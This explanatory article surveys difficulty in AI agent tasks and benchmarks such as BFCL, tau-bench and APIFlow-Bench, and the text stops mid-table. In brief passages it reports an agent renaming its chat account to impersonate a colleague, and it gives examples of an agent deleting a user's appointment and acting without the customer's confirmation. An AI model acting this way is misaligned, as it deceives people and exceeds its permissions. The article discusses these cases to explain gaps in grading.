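# Difficulty levels of AI agent tasks, from single tool calls to long software and desktop work

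## What an agent task is and what makes up its difficulty

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. Agents look up records, repair software, fill in forms and operate desktop programs. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Some tasks require only one correct function call, while others take a skilled person an hour or two. No common scale of difficulty covers them all. Some benchmark designers label tasks easy, medium or hard by hand. Others use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate difficulty from which agents solved which tasks, and others time skilled people doing the tasks.

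### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to "find half an hour this week when Ana and Ben are both free, and book it." The agent consists of a language model, which on its own can only read and write text, and a scaffold, often called a harness, which is the software around the model. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. In this case, one tool lists a person's appointments and another creates an appointment. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request such as `list_events(person="Ana", week="current")`. The scaffold runs the call against the calendar service and returns the output to the model as an observation.

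The model can request both calendars at once in its first step, since neither request depends on the other. It reads the two lists, finds a gap on Thursday at two and calls the tool that creates appointments. The service returns an error, because Ben's calendar rejects meetings on Thursday afternoons. The model tries Friday at ten, receives a confirmation, tells the user and stops. The attempt took three steps and four tool calls before that final message, and the full record of the attempt is the trajectory. The calendar service is the environment. Its state is everything in it that affects which action is right next, including the Thursday rule, which the agent could not see until its first booking attempt failed.

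Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, put the loop in the standard notation of agent theory. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$ that reveals only part of it. A policy $\pi$, the rule by which the agent acts, then picks an action $a_t$ in the light of the observation and the instruction $i$:

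$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$$

The trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions $((o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), \ldots)$. It ends when the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reaches a step limit. Practical agents keep a memory of earlier observations, because a policy that used only the latest observation would fail at the calendar task if Ana's list arrived one step before Ben's.

After the loop ends, a grader checks whether the attempt succeeded. For the meeting, the grader could be a short program that checks the calendar for a half-hour appointment with both people at a time when both had been free. It should ignore the agent's closing message. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

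The same guide points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers on long tasks, finds that the scaffold often limits how long a task an agent can finish. A low score can therefore come from a hard task, a weak model or a poor scaffold.

### Three tiers in common use

People who build and test agents often sort tasks into three rough tiers. The lowest tier is single tool calls, where the model gets a request and a list of functions and has to produce one correct call. The middle tier is multi-step work in a code repository (the files that make up a software project), where the agent reads, edits and runs code. The highest tier is long tasks in a graphical operating system, where the agent looks at screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard to work in several programs.

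These tiers are only a convention, and published work divides the field in other ways. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) limits "tool use" to a single tool call and treats any sequence of calls as planning. Anthropic's guide lists coding, research, conversational and computer-use agents as kinds of agent, without ranking them. The benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's release page for a recent model, also uses labels for types of work, such as "agentic coding" and "business workflows", rather than levels. There is no fixed definition of a long task either. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) find that definitions are inconsistent across benchmarks. They doubt that one definition could work for all of them, because a robot-control agent may break down after a handful of actions, while a web agent can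 handle that many.

Another problem with the tiers is that they change the interface and the amount of work at the same time. Tasks in the lowest tier take one decision and use typed function calls, while tasks in the highest take hundreds of decisions and use screenshots. But the interface doesn't determine the amount of work. Switching a browser to dark mode is a desktop task that takes a few clicks, and a command-line job with no graphics can take a full working day. If an agent writes correct function calls but fails at an afternoon of desktop work, the tiers don't show whether the screenshots or the length of the job caused the failure.

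### The features that distinguish tasks

Comparing tasks feature by feature avoids this confusion, and the idea is older than language models. In 1986, Wood split the complexity of human tasks into the number of distinct acts and pieces of information, the dependencies among the acts, and change over time. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) applies this scheme to industrial decision-making. Agent tasks can be compared in a similar way using six features: task length, human time, planning depth, state, feedback and interface.

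Task length is the number of steps an attempt takes. Looking up when tomorrow's meeting starts takes one step. Wang, Bai and colleagues count at least eight actions for buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars in a web shop, from the search through the price filter to the checkout. They call this minimum the intrinsic horizon, the number of effective actions the best possible policy needs. Real attempts run longer, and the extra steps reflect the agent more than the task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can stretch twenty operations to eighty. In one run they describe, only two of an agent's 98 actions changed anything in the environment. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question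 to somebody else and waited for a reply through the remaining 81 turns.

Longer tasks are harder even when every step is easy. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent and never repaired, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake in about 37 percent of attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) treats execution, meaning carrying out the steps, as a separate source of failure that would remain even with a perfect plan.

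Human time is how long a skilled person needs for the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study from the research organisation METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed professionals who knew the field but were new to the particular task. Their tasks range from picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes about three seconds, to speeding up a program that simulates past trades by writing custom code for graphics processors, which takes eight hours. Human time includes reading and thinking as well as acting, so it need not follow the number of steps. A programmer may study a fault for an hour and then change one line. Human time puts different kinds of tasks on one scale, so METR uses it to define an agent's time horizon, which is the human time of tasks that the agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

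Planning depth is the longest chain of decisions in which each depends on the one before. Renaming two hundred files by a fixed rule involves two hundred operations but a depth of one, since the agent can write a single script without looking at any result. Getting an old mail server to start may take only six commands and still have a depth of six, if each error message determines what to try next. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, borrow two terms from parallel computing to keep such cases apart. The work of a task is the number of operations it needs when the state is fully known. Its depth is the number of turns, or steps, that must follow one another because the agent can choose the commands of each only after reading the output of the last:

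$$D^* = \min_{\pi} \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} n_{\pi}(e)$$

Here $n_{\pi}(e)$ is the number of turns that strategy $\pi$ needs from the starting state $e$. The set $\mathcal{E}$ contains the starting states that the agent cannot tell apart before it acts, because they differ only in details the instruction leaves open, such as file contents or software versions. Depth is the number of turns the best strategy needs in the worst of these states. A script with a branch ("if this port is taken, use the next") does not add to the depth, because the agent can foresee both outcomes and write commands for both in a single turn. Depth does increase by a turn when the agent gets an error message it could not have foreseen.

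Wang, Bai and colleagues use a different measure, the number of decision points along the longest path through the task. The two measures can give different results. For example, a script with three foreseeable branches in a row has three decision points but a depth of one by the definition of Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues' definition seems more useful for agents because it identifies the points where an agent has to look because planning ahead is not enough.

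State varies in size and in how much of it the agent can see. Correcting a spelling mistake in a one-page document that is open on the screen involves almost no state, and all of it is visible. At the other extreme, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long desktop work, describes an expense claim. The agent must find the right amount on a cluttered receipt, the evidence for the order in an email account and on a bank website, and the employee's details in an earlier report that the instruction does not mention. A new email then arrives mid-task and changes what the claim must contain. The state also includes everything behind the front window, which a screenshot does not show. State can also drop out of view after the agent has seen it. Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of a task from the amount of text a model can attend to at once. A scaffold can summarise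 earlier steps so that a model with a short context can complete a long task, but the summary may omit a detail that matters later.

Feedback is information during the task about whether the work so far is right, so a grader's verdict that arrives only after the attempt doesn't count. The speed and clarity of feedback both matter. An agent repairing a function may have tests that run in seconds and identify the failing line. Kwa and colleagues describe a task with less clear feedback, in which an agent tunes a network of computers that occasionally slows down on its own. When it does, the agent cannot easily tell whether its last change was the cause. Their list of features that make tasks "messy" also includes having no way to check an answer along the way, and early mistakes that permanently lower the achievable score.

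The interface determines what the agent can observe and which actions it can take. An agent with a `send_email` command can send a message in one call. An agent with only a mouse and keyboard has to open the mail program, find the right button, convert "click Send" into screen coordinates and check that the window has closed. This takes more steps, and each one can fail. Sager and colleagues distinguish between task-specific commands, simulated mouse and keyboard input, direct access to named screen elements, and code that the agent writes and runs.

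Tasks can also be hard for reasons outside the six features. A one-step task can be very hard if it requires rare knowledge. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) adds "organisational difficulty", which arises when other people hold the needed information or authority. Working out an employee's service date after a merger takes only trivial arithmetic, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, some of whom contradict each other. The paper examines 522 prominent benchmarks, of which 118 are presented as covering any such condition. Most of the 522 give the agent its objective, information and permissions at the start.

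### Grading an attempt

How hard a task is also depends on what the grader accepts. Single tool calls allow the simplest method, which is to compare the call with a reference call the designer wrote in advance. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard scores calls against abstract syntax trees, as *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) notes. These trees break a call into its function, parameters and values. The method takes little work to set up, because nobody has to build a working calendar to check a calendar request. It suits requests with only one right answer, because an agent that books Friday at eleven fails against a reference that specifies ten, even if both slots were free. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that grading can also be too lenient, because a check that a call is well formed can miss a wrong or invented value. Running the call and checking the result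 catches more errors.

A grader can instead inspect the final state of the environment and accept any sequence of actions that produces the right result. For an online purchase, it looks for the order in the shop's database and ignores the confirmation page. This method is only as reliable as the designer's list of things to check. If the agent deleted Ben's dental appointment to make room for the meeting, a grader that looked only for the new entry would still pass the run. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this as a common gap, because a run that completes the request often counts as a success whatever else it changed.

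Software tasks need a third grading method, running the agent's code against tests, because many different programs can do the same job correctly. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from problem reports in open-source Python projects, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none that worked before. Tests can also check for requirements the task never stated. Anthropic cites a task whose instructions didn't specify where to save a script, though the tests checked for the file in one particular place. For qualities that code can't check, such as whether an email suits its reader, designers use a language model or a person as the grader.

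All these methods yield a verdict on single requirements, and there are two usual ways to turn the verdicts into a score for a benchmark. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints met per task. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives both as formulas, where $s_i$ is the score on task $i$, between 0 and 1, and $N$ is the number of tasks:

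$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

Partial scores and binary completion can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose there are four tasks with ten equally weighted checkpoints each. An agent that meets nine checkpoints in every task has a partial score of 90 and a binary completion of 0. An agent that finishes three tasks and meets no checkpoints in the fourth scores 75 on both. *OSWorld 2.0* uses checkpoints because pass-or-fail scoring gives zero both to an agent that makes no progress and to one that misses only a last verification step. But binary completion is the closer measure for somebody who needs the expense claim accepted. It also becomes stricter as the number of checkpoints grows. An agent that meets each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, would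 have an expected partial score of 95 but complete about a quarter of its tasks.

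## One function call: the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a public benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, that tests whether language models correctly call functions, which are tools with a name and a fixed list of parameters. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, call it the de facto standard for such tests. The benchmark started with single requests. Later versions added requests contributed by users, then conversations, then web searches and memory. The older categories remain, so the benchmark now ranges from single calls to short multi-step tasks.

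### Grading one call

An item consists of a user's request, a description of the available functions and a reference answer. In one item, which Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces, the user describes a game in which a die shows a six on 60 percent of rolls, and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model also receives a schema, a structured description of the function it may call. In simplified notation it looks like this:

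```
calc_binomial_probability
  n: integer, required   (number of trials)
  k: integer, required   (number of successes)
  p: float, required     (probability of success)
```

The reference answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The model can produce this call without needing the formula, but it has to find the three numbers in the story, assign each to the right parameter and convert "60%" to 0.6.

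The evaluator parses the output into an abstract syntax tree, which records the type of each value, and compares the tree with the reference. A call to `binomial_probability` fails because the function name is wrong, a call without `p` fails because a parameter is missing, and `p="0.6"` fails because the quotation marks turn the number into text. Spacing and the order of named arguments don't matter, so `calc_binomial_probability(p=0.6, n=20, k=5)` passes.

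Suppose the model overlooks the loaded die and writes `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.1667)`. The function exists, all three parameters are present, and their types are right, so the call would run without an error. It would return about 13 percent, when the true answer is about 0.13 percent. The evaluator rejects the call only because the value of `p` differs from the reference.

The die item belongs to a set whose calls the evaluator can also run, but for most of the benchmark it checks only the syntax tree. Patil and colleagues chose to check structure so that the test could cover thousands of functions without running them all. This check rejects some correct calls. Lists must match in order, as *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) notes, even where the order may not matter to the user. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports correct calls that the matcher rejected because their arguments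 contained nested structures.

### Several functions, several calls, or none

Four categories differ in how many functions are available and how many calls the request needs. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) uses them to test released versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The scores are percentages of items passed.

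| Category | Functions offered | Calls needed | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one | one | 400 | 91.8 | 95.5 |
| Multiple | two to four | one | 200 | 91.5 | 96.0 |
| Parallel | one or more | several | 200 | 83.5 | 91.5 |
| Parallel-multiple | several | several | 200 | 81.0 | 89.5 |

The die question is a "simple" item. It becomes a "multiple" item when the model also receives a weather function and has to pick the right one. The choice adds almost no difficulty for these two models, perhaps because a weather function is obviously unrelated to a question about dice.

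Parallel items need more than one call. If a user asks for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5, for example, the model has to write two calls and match each artist to the right duration. One wrong call fails the whole item, which may explain most of the drop in the table. If the 8-billion-parameter model gets a single call right 95.5 percent of the time, it would get two independent calls right about 91 percent of the time, close to its actual score of 91.5 percent.

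Parallel-multiple items combine both demands. For example, a user might ask for the weather in Ottawa and a probability in the same message. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), three fine-tuned models made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 5.5 to 36 percent of these items.

The four categories require almost no planning. Popescu and colleagues represent a task as a set of calls plus the links in which one call uses another's output. None of the four categories has such links, so the model could send every call in its first step. Popescu and colleagues also ran NESTful, a benchmark in which later calls need earlier results. Qwen3-8B passed 93.6 percent of the BFCL items but reached the right final answer on only 34.5 percent of NESTful's.

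In the irrelevance category, the correct response is to make no call. *BFCL-v4*, from the documentation of the EvalScope evaluation library, gives the example of a user who wants the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres. The only available function computes body mass index from weight and height. A model could fill in both parameters and produce a valid call with a meaningless result. Overlaps like the shared word "height" cause errors. One of the three models in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity* called `lawsuit_search` when asked about traffic laws in Texas. The models each made unwanted calls on 6 to 17 of the 240 irrelevance items.

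Irrelevance scores mean little on their own, since a model that never calls a function would get 100 percent. They can also fall as other scores rise. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), fine-tuning a small model raised its multi-turn score from 21.9 to 26.6 percent but lowered its irrelevance detection score from 88.8 to 75.0 percent.

The items described so far come from the benchmark's designers. According to Salesforce's announcement of a later collaboration with the Berkeley group, version 2 added "live" items, built from functions and requests that hobbyists and companies contributed. The live items seem harder. The fine-tuned model in *Small agents* passed 95.3 percent of the simple Python items but 76.5 percent of the live ones. Untidy wording may be one reason. Another may be that more than three quarters of the live items that require a call also require choosing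 among functions.

Two benchmarks from 2023 had already sorted tool use into levels. API-Bank, by Li and colleagues, has three: calling a known API (a service that other programs can call), finding the right API first, and planning a series of such calls. ToolBench, by Qin and colleagues, uses more than 16,000 real APIs and separates requests for one tool from requests that combine several, either from one broad category or from one narrower collection. In both benchmarks, finding the right tool is part of the difficulty, whereas BFCL's early categories give the model a short list. Qwen3 models of different sizes now score about the same on API-Bank. Popescu and colleagues measured 79.4, 78.7 and 79.9 percent for the versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly on single calls. This plateau near 80 percent suggests that many of the remaining failures are due to something other than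 model size, possibly the reference answers.

### Conversations with a scripted user

In 2025 Patil and colleagues found that the best models did very well on one-off requests but had trouble remembering context, managing long conversations and deciding when not to act. Version 3 of the benchmark tests these abilities with 800 conversations. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before the next one, which may take several steps. The agent works in simulated environments. *RC-GRPO* (2026) reports that these include a Linux-style file system, a social network and a support-ticket system, and that conversations usually last three to ten turns. The agent has to keep track of its changes, because a file it moves in the first turn will be somewhere else in the third.

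The conversations fall into four categories of 200 each. In the base category, the user supplies everything the agent needs. The long-context category has the same kind of task but adds a large amount of irrelevant data. This data comes from the environment, since the user's messages average 808 characters in both categories by EvalScope's count. In the missing-function category, a necessary tool is unavailable for one turn, and in the missing-parameter category, the user's message omits a necessary value. In these last two categories, the agent should say what is missing or ask for it, and the script supplies it in the next turn.

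The grader compares the state of the agent's environment after each turn with the state that a reference series of calls produces, instead of matching trees. It also checks that the agent has obtained every result that the reference calls return. The agent fails a turn if it makes no calls when the reference includes at least one, and a single failed turn fails the whole conversation.

After a strong model scored surprisingly low, Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that these rules don't reward agents for asking for missing information. The reference makes no call in the turn with the missing information, so the grader skips that turn. If a user orders shares without naming the company, an agent can ask which company or guess and place the order without affecting its score for that turn. A bad guess can still cause a failure later because of the state it leaves behind. The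 script never replies to questions, so an agent that asks a second time may fail the item for making no call in that turn. The designers added a check of the skipped turn in October 2024, but they removed it eight days later and decided to test only whether the model performs correctly once the information arrives.

Liu and Han noticed that the benchmark already contains what a proper test would need. Most items with missing information have a twin in the base category, identical except that the information is there. The two researchers selected 223 pairs in which the requested action changes the environment, such as placing an order or moving a file. They then measured how often a model attempts a change when it has the information and how often it holds back when it doesn't:

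$$\text{decision accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{attempt} \mid \text{complete}] + \Pr[\text{no attempt} \mid \text{missing}]\big)$$

A model that always acts scores 50 percent, and so does a model that never acts. Four of the seven models they compared show how far this measure departs from the official score:

| Model | Official score, information missing | Official score, complete twins | Acts when complete | Holds back when missing | Decision accuracy |
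|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 32.7 | 39.1 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 57.6 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 77.5 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9 | 25.8 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

OpenAI's gpt-5.4 ranks sixth of seven on the official score for these items but first in accuracy on the decision they were built to test. Its lead is small and the top models' confidence intervals overlap, so the new ranking is less certain than the finding that the official score does not capture that decision.

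A prompt experiment by Liu and Han supports that finding. They instructed gpt-5.4 to act directly and not to ask questions. Its official score on missing-parameter items rose from 31.5 to 45.0 percent, and its score on complete twins rose by 23.5 points. Decision accuracy barely changed, because the model now acted more often whether or not it had the information. In about 55 percent of the conversations that went from fail to pass, the model had previously stopped making calls too early, and the new instruction made it continue. Much of gpt-5.4's low score therefore reflects behavior that one instruction can change rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

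The state comparison can also be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 200 BFCL attempts by the model MiniMax-M2.7 and disagreed with the official verdict on 40. Some attempts had failed because of differences in punctuation or in parts of the state unrelated to the request.

All the scores for released models so far in this section come from outside researchers, not the models' developers. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the multi-turn scores don't show how close the leading models are to the ceiling. This matters less for single requests, because an open model with 8 billion parameters already passes more than 90% of them. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can nearly saturate the designers' single requests, scoring so high that the items no longer separate good models, and still fail the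 multi-turn conversations.

A very low score can also have a technical cause. In Popescu and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 0 percent on both parallel categories but 78.8 percent on API-Bank. Liu and Han cite work by Wang in which one model's BFCL score rose from 0 to 96 percent when only the software that passes its calls along changed.

### Web search, memory and the weights of version 4

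In July 2025, Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, announced version 4, which added tasks in which the agent has to look things up or remember them. One web-search question asks how many games a football team won in 2024, describing the team only as the one from the birthplace of the 2024 Super Bowl halftime performer. The agent has to identify the performer (Usher), his birthplace (Dallas) and the team (the Cowboys), then find the team's record (seven wins). Each search depends on the previous answer, so these questions require multi-step planning, which the single-request categories do not. The benchmark runs 100 questions with short text previews in the search results and 100 without. Without previews, the agent has much less evidence for deciding which pages to open.

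The memory category tests whether an agent can answer questions from information it stored earlier. The same 155 questions run with three kinds of store: one that finds entries by an exact key, one that finds them by similarity of meaning, and a running summary. Wizwand's *Agentic memory on BFCL V4*, a listing of benchmark results, shows December 2025 scores for QwenLong-L1.5-30B-A3B, a model for long texts, of 16.8 percent with each of the searchable stores and 40 percent with the summary. Since the questions are identical, the gap comes from how the store works and how well the model uses it, so the difficulty depends partly on the scaffold.

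The overall score combines all these groups with fixed weights. EvalScope gives the formula, and *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) adds that the 40 percent weight for "agentic" tasks is split equally between web search and memory.

| Group | Weight | Scored items |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, written by the designers | 10% | 1,150 |
| Single requests, contributed by users | 10% | 1,351 |
| Irrelevance | 10% | 1,124 |
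| Multi-turn conversations | 30% | 800 |
| Web search | 20% | 200 |
| Memory | 20% | 465 |

Single requests, including irrelevance items, make up 71 percent of the scored items but only 30 percent of the score. The designers evidently think that models now differ mainly in how they handle conversations, searches and memory, which fits what Patil and colleagues found in 2025. The weights reflect a judgement about what should count, so they don't show how much harder a web search is than a single call.

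The weights also make overall scores easy to misread. Web search requires a paid search service, and some researchers leave it out. The official software's documentation, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, warns that summary scores count any category that was not run as zero, so a perfect model tested without web search would get 80. *ImproveAnyTask* instead drops the category and rescales the other weights, so conversations count for 37.5 percent. It cautions that the result is not comparable with the official overall score.

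## Dependent calls on shared data: τ-bench and APIFlow-Bench

In most of the Berkeley benchmark's single requests, the model can write every call before it sees any result. But an agent working on a company's records often needs the result of one call to write the next. Some calls also change the records, so a mistake such as cancelling the wrong order can make the right outcome impossible, even if the later calls are correct.

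τ-bench, short for Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark, tests this kind of work in customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulated an online shop with 1,000 orders and an airline with 2,000 reservations. They wrote 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline.

### A return that rules out an exchange

In one shop task, a second language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. This model follows instructions that the agent cannot see. It must make both requests together. If the shop allows only one, Davis wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

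The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a policy document with the shop's rules. A customer may return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. A return changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", and the exchange tool rejects any order whose status is not "delivered". The bottle, bed and chair are in the same order, so Davis has to choose. A successful attempt could go like this:

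1. The agent asks who the customer is and calls `find_user_id_by_name_zip` with her name and postcode. The tool returns a customer ID.
2. It uses the ID to look up her profile, which lists her orders and payment methods.
3. It looks up the order and gets the price of each item.
4. It looks up the pet bed and the office chair, to find the cheapest versions in stock.
5. It tells Davis that the return would save her 54.04 dollars and the exchange 41.64.
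6. Davis picks the return and confirms. The agent calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.

Each lookup needs an identifier from the one before, so the planning depth is about six, compared with one for the question about the loaded die. Only the sixth step changes the database. If the agent had made the exchange as soon as Davis mentioned it, the tool would have accepted the call, and she could no longer have returned the bottle.

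After the conversation, a program checks whether the database is identical to the one that the reference call produces, and whether the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The score is the product of the two checks, so the agent has to pass both:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}$$

The wording of the conversation and the number of lookups don't affect the grade. This grading method requires each task to have exactly one correct outcome. To find ambiguous tasks, Yao and colleagues ran an agent more than 40 times on each shop task and inspected every task it rarely or never solved.

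The check still passes some bad attempts. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy and score 1. The check can also fail a good solution. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of an airline task in which a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow changes to such tickets, so the reference outcome is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 found a legitimate way to make the change by upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights.

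Of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-4o did best, completing 61.2 percent of the shop tasks and 35.2 percent of the airline tasks. When the researchers removed the policy document, the shop score fell by only 4.4 points, while the airline score fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent. An agent can apparently guess most of the shop's rules from common sense, but it has to read rules such as the airline's baggage allowances, which depend on membership tier and cabin class. In more than half of the shop failures, the agent passed a wrong argument to a tool or gave the customer wrong information. In about a fifth of the failures, it dealt with only part of a request, for example correcting the address on one order when the customer wanted it corrected on all of them.

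### Succeeding every time: pass^k

A shop that processes thousands of returns needs an agent that handles the same request correctly each time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which makes sense when tests can pick out the working program. If an agent attempts each task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates are:

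$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right] \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks eight times each. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts at a task. The agent solves task B in the table six times, so 15 of those 70 choices contain only successes, and pass^4 for that task is 15/70, or 21 percent.

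| Task | Successes in 8 attempts | Single-attempt rate | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 6 | 75% | 21% | 100% |
| C | 2 | 25% | 0% | 79% |
| Average | | 67% | 40% | 93% |

The score falls as $k$ grows because every attempt is another chance to fail. A task that the agent solves with probability $p$ contributes $p^k$ to the average, which shrinks quickly unless $p$ is close to 1. How far the average falls depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. In the shop, gpt-4o scored 61 percent on a single attempt but below 25 percent at pass^8. Its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent if every task had had the same 61 percent chance of success, and 61 percent if it had solved each task either always or never. The measured value lies between the two, so gpt-4o solved some tasks reliably and others only on some attempts, even though the request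 and the database stayed the same and only the wording of the conversation varied.

### When the customer has to act: τ²-bench

Only the agent can change anything in the shop and the airline, but in technical support the fault may be in a phone that only the customer can touch. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) adds a telecom company in which the simulated customer has 30 tools of their own, for actions such as reading the phone's status bar or switching off airplane mode. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. If a customer abroad has no mobile data because roaming is off in the company's system and airplane mode is on, the agent can enable roaming itself but has to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode. It learns the state of the phone only from the customer.

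A program assembles the telecom tasks from individual faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, the calls that repair it and a check that the repair worked. The combinations yield 2,285 tasks, of which the researchers used 114. The agent based on gpt-4.1 completed 74 percent of the shop tasks and 56 percent of the airline tasks, but only 34 percent of the telecom tasks.

To measure how much difficulty came from working through another person, Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a customer. The agent received a ticket describing the problem and controlled both sets of tools. Adding the customer back lowered the score of gpt-4.1 by 18 points and that of OpenAI's o4-mini by 25. The drop reflects more than the loss of direct control, because the ticket also states the criteria for success and saves the agent from having to find out from the customer what is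 wrong. In a third setting, the agent worked with the customer but received the full list of necessary calls in advance. Scores were higher than in the normal setting, especially for o4-mini, so some failures also came from working out the repair.

Success also fell as repairs took more actions. With a customer, both models' success rates were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Without a customer, they scored 30 or 40 points higher on short repairs, but less than 20 points higher on long ones. Communication therefore doesn't explain all of the difficulty of long repairs.

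The simulated customers make mistakes too. Annotators who read the conversations found that a customer error made the task impossible in 12 percent of the shop conversations, 13 percent of the airline ones and 6 percent of the telecom ones. With that customer model, even a perfect agent would complete only about 88 percent of the shop tasks. Its pass^k would be lower still, because the customer could err in any of the k attempts. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone's tools, which limit what the customer can do and report.

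### The same subtasks alone and in chains: APIFlow-Bench

In τ²-bench, repairs that need more actions also involve different faults, so comparing them with shorter repairs doesn't isolate the effect of length. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the developer-tools company Postman, provides a closer comparison. It contains 467 tasks in 13 generated worlds, each a simulated web service with its own data and storyline. Of the tasks, 241 have a single subtask and 226 have a chain of up to 20 subtasks.

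In one task, a nightly data transfer fails because its access token, a temporary password, has expired. The error message gives the address where the agent can get a new one. The agent then has to fetch a live reading and report its value and reference number. An outdated version of the service returns a different number, and a summary page returns a rounded one.

The agent has the same seven tools in every task: `read`, `write`, `edit`, `search`, `execute`, `clarify` and `report_blocked`. The last two let it ask a question or explain why it cannot continue, but an attempt that ends this way doesn't count as a success. The grader traces the reading in the agent's workspace back to the response that should have supplied it, so a lucky guess fails. It also compares the final answer with the reference answer field by field, so an agent can do all the work and still fail by leaving out the reference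 number.

A language model generated each world one subtask at a time, starting every new subtask from the state that the earlier ones had left. A subtask entered the benchmark only if a weaker model solved it in at least three of ten attempts. Eleven worlds reached the full 20 subtasks, and the other two stopped at 14 and 5. Wan and colleagues found that they could not make single subtasks hard by adding obstacles, because the weaker model overcame those that the documentation or an error message revealed, and hidden ones made the subtask impossible. The only change that left stronger models room to fail was making the sequence of subtasks longer.

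A chain of length 20 starts from the world's original state and gives the agent one goal, centred on the twentieth subtask. The agent has to do only the earlier work that this goal depends on, which is often much less than the 19 preceding subtasks. On the chains that Wan and colleagues consider sound, the median successful attempt at length 20 took 14 tool calls.

APIFlow-Bench tested 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, with five attempts per task. The models range from gpt-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small ones such as gpt-5.4-mini, and all ran in the same simple scaffold. The table gives the percentage of attempts that five of these models passed.

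| Model | Single | 5 subtasks | 10 | 15 | 20 |
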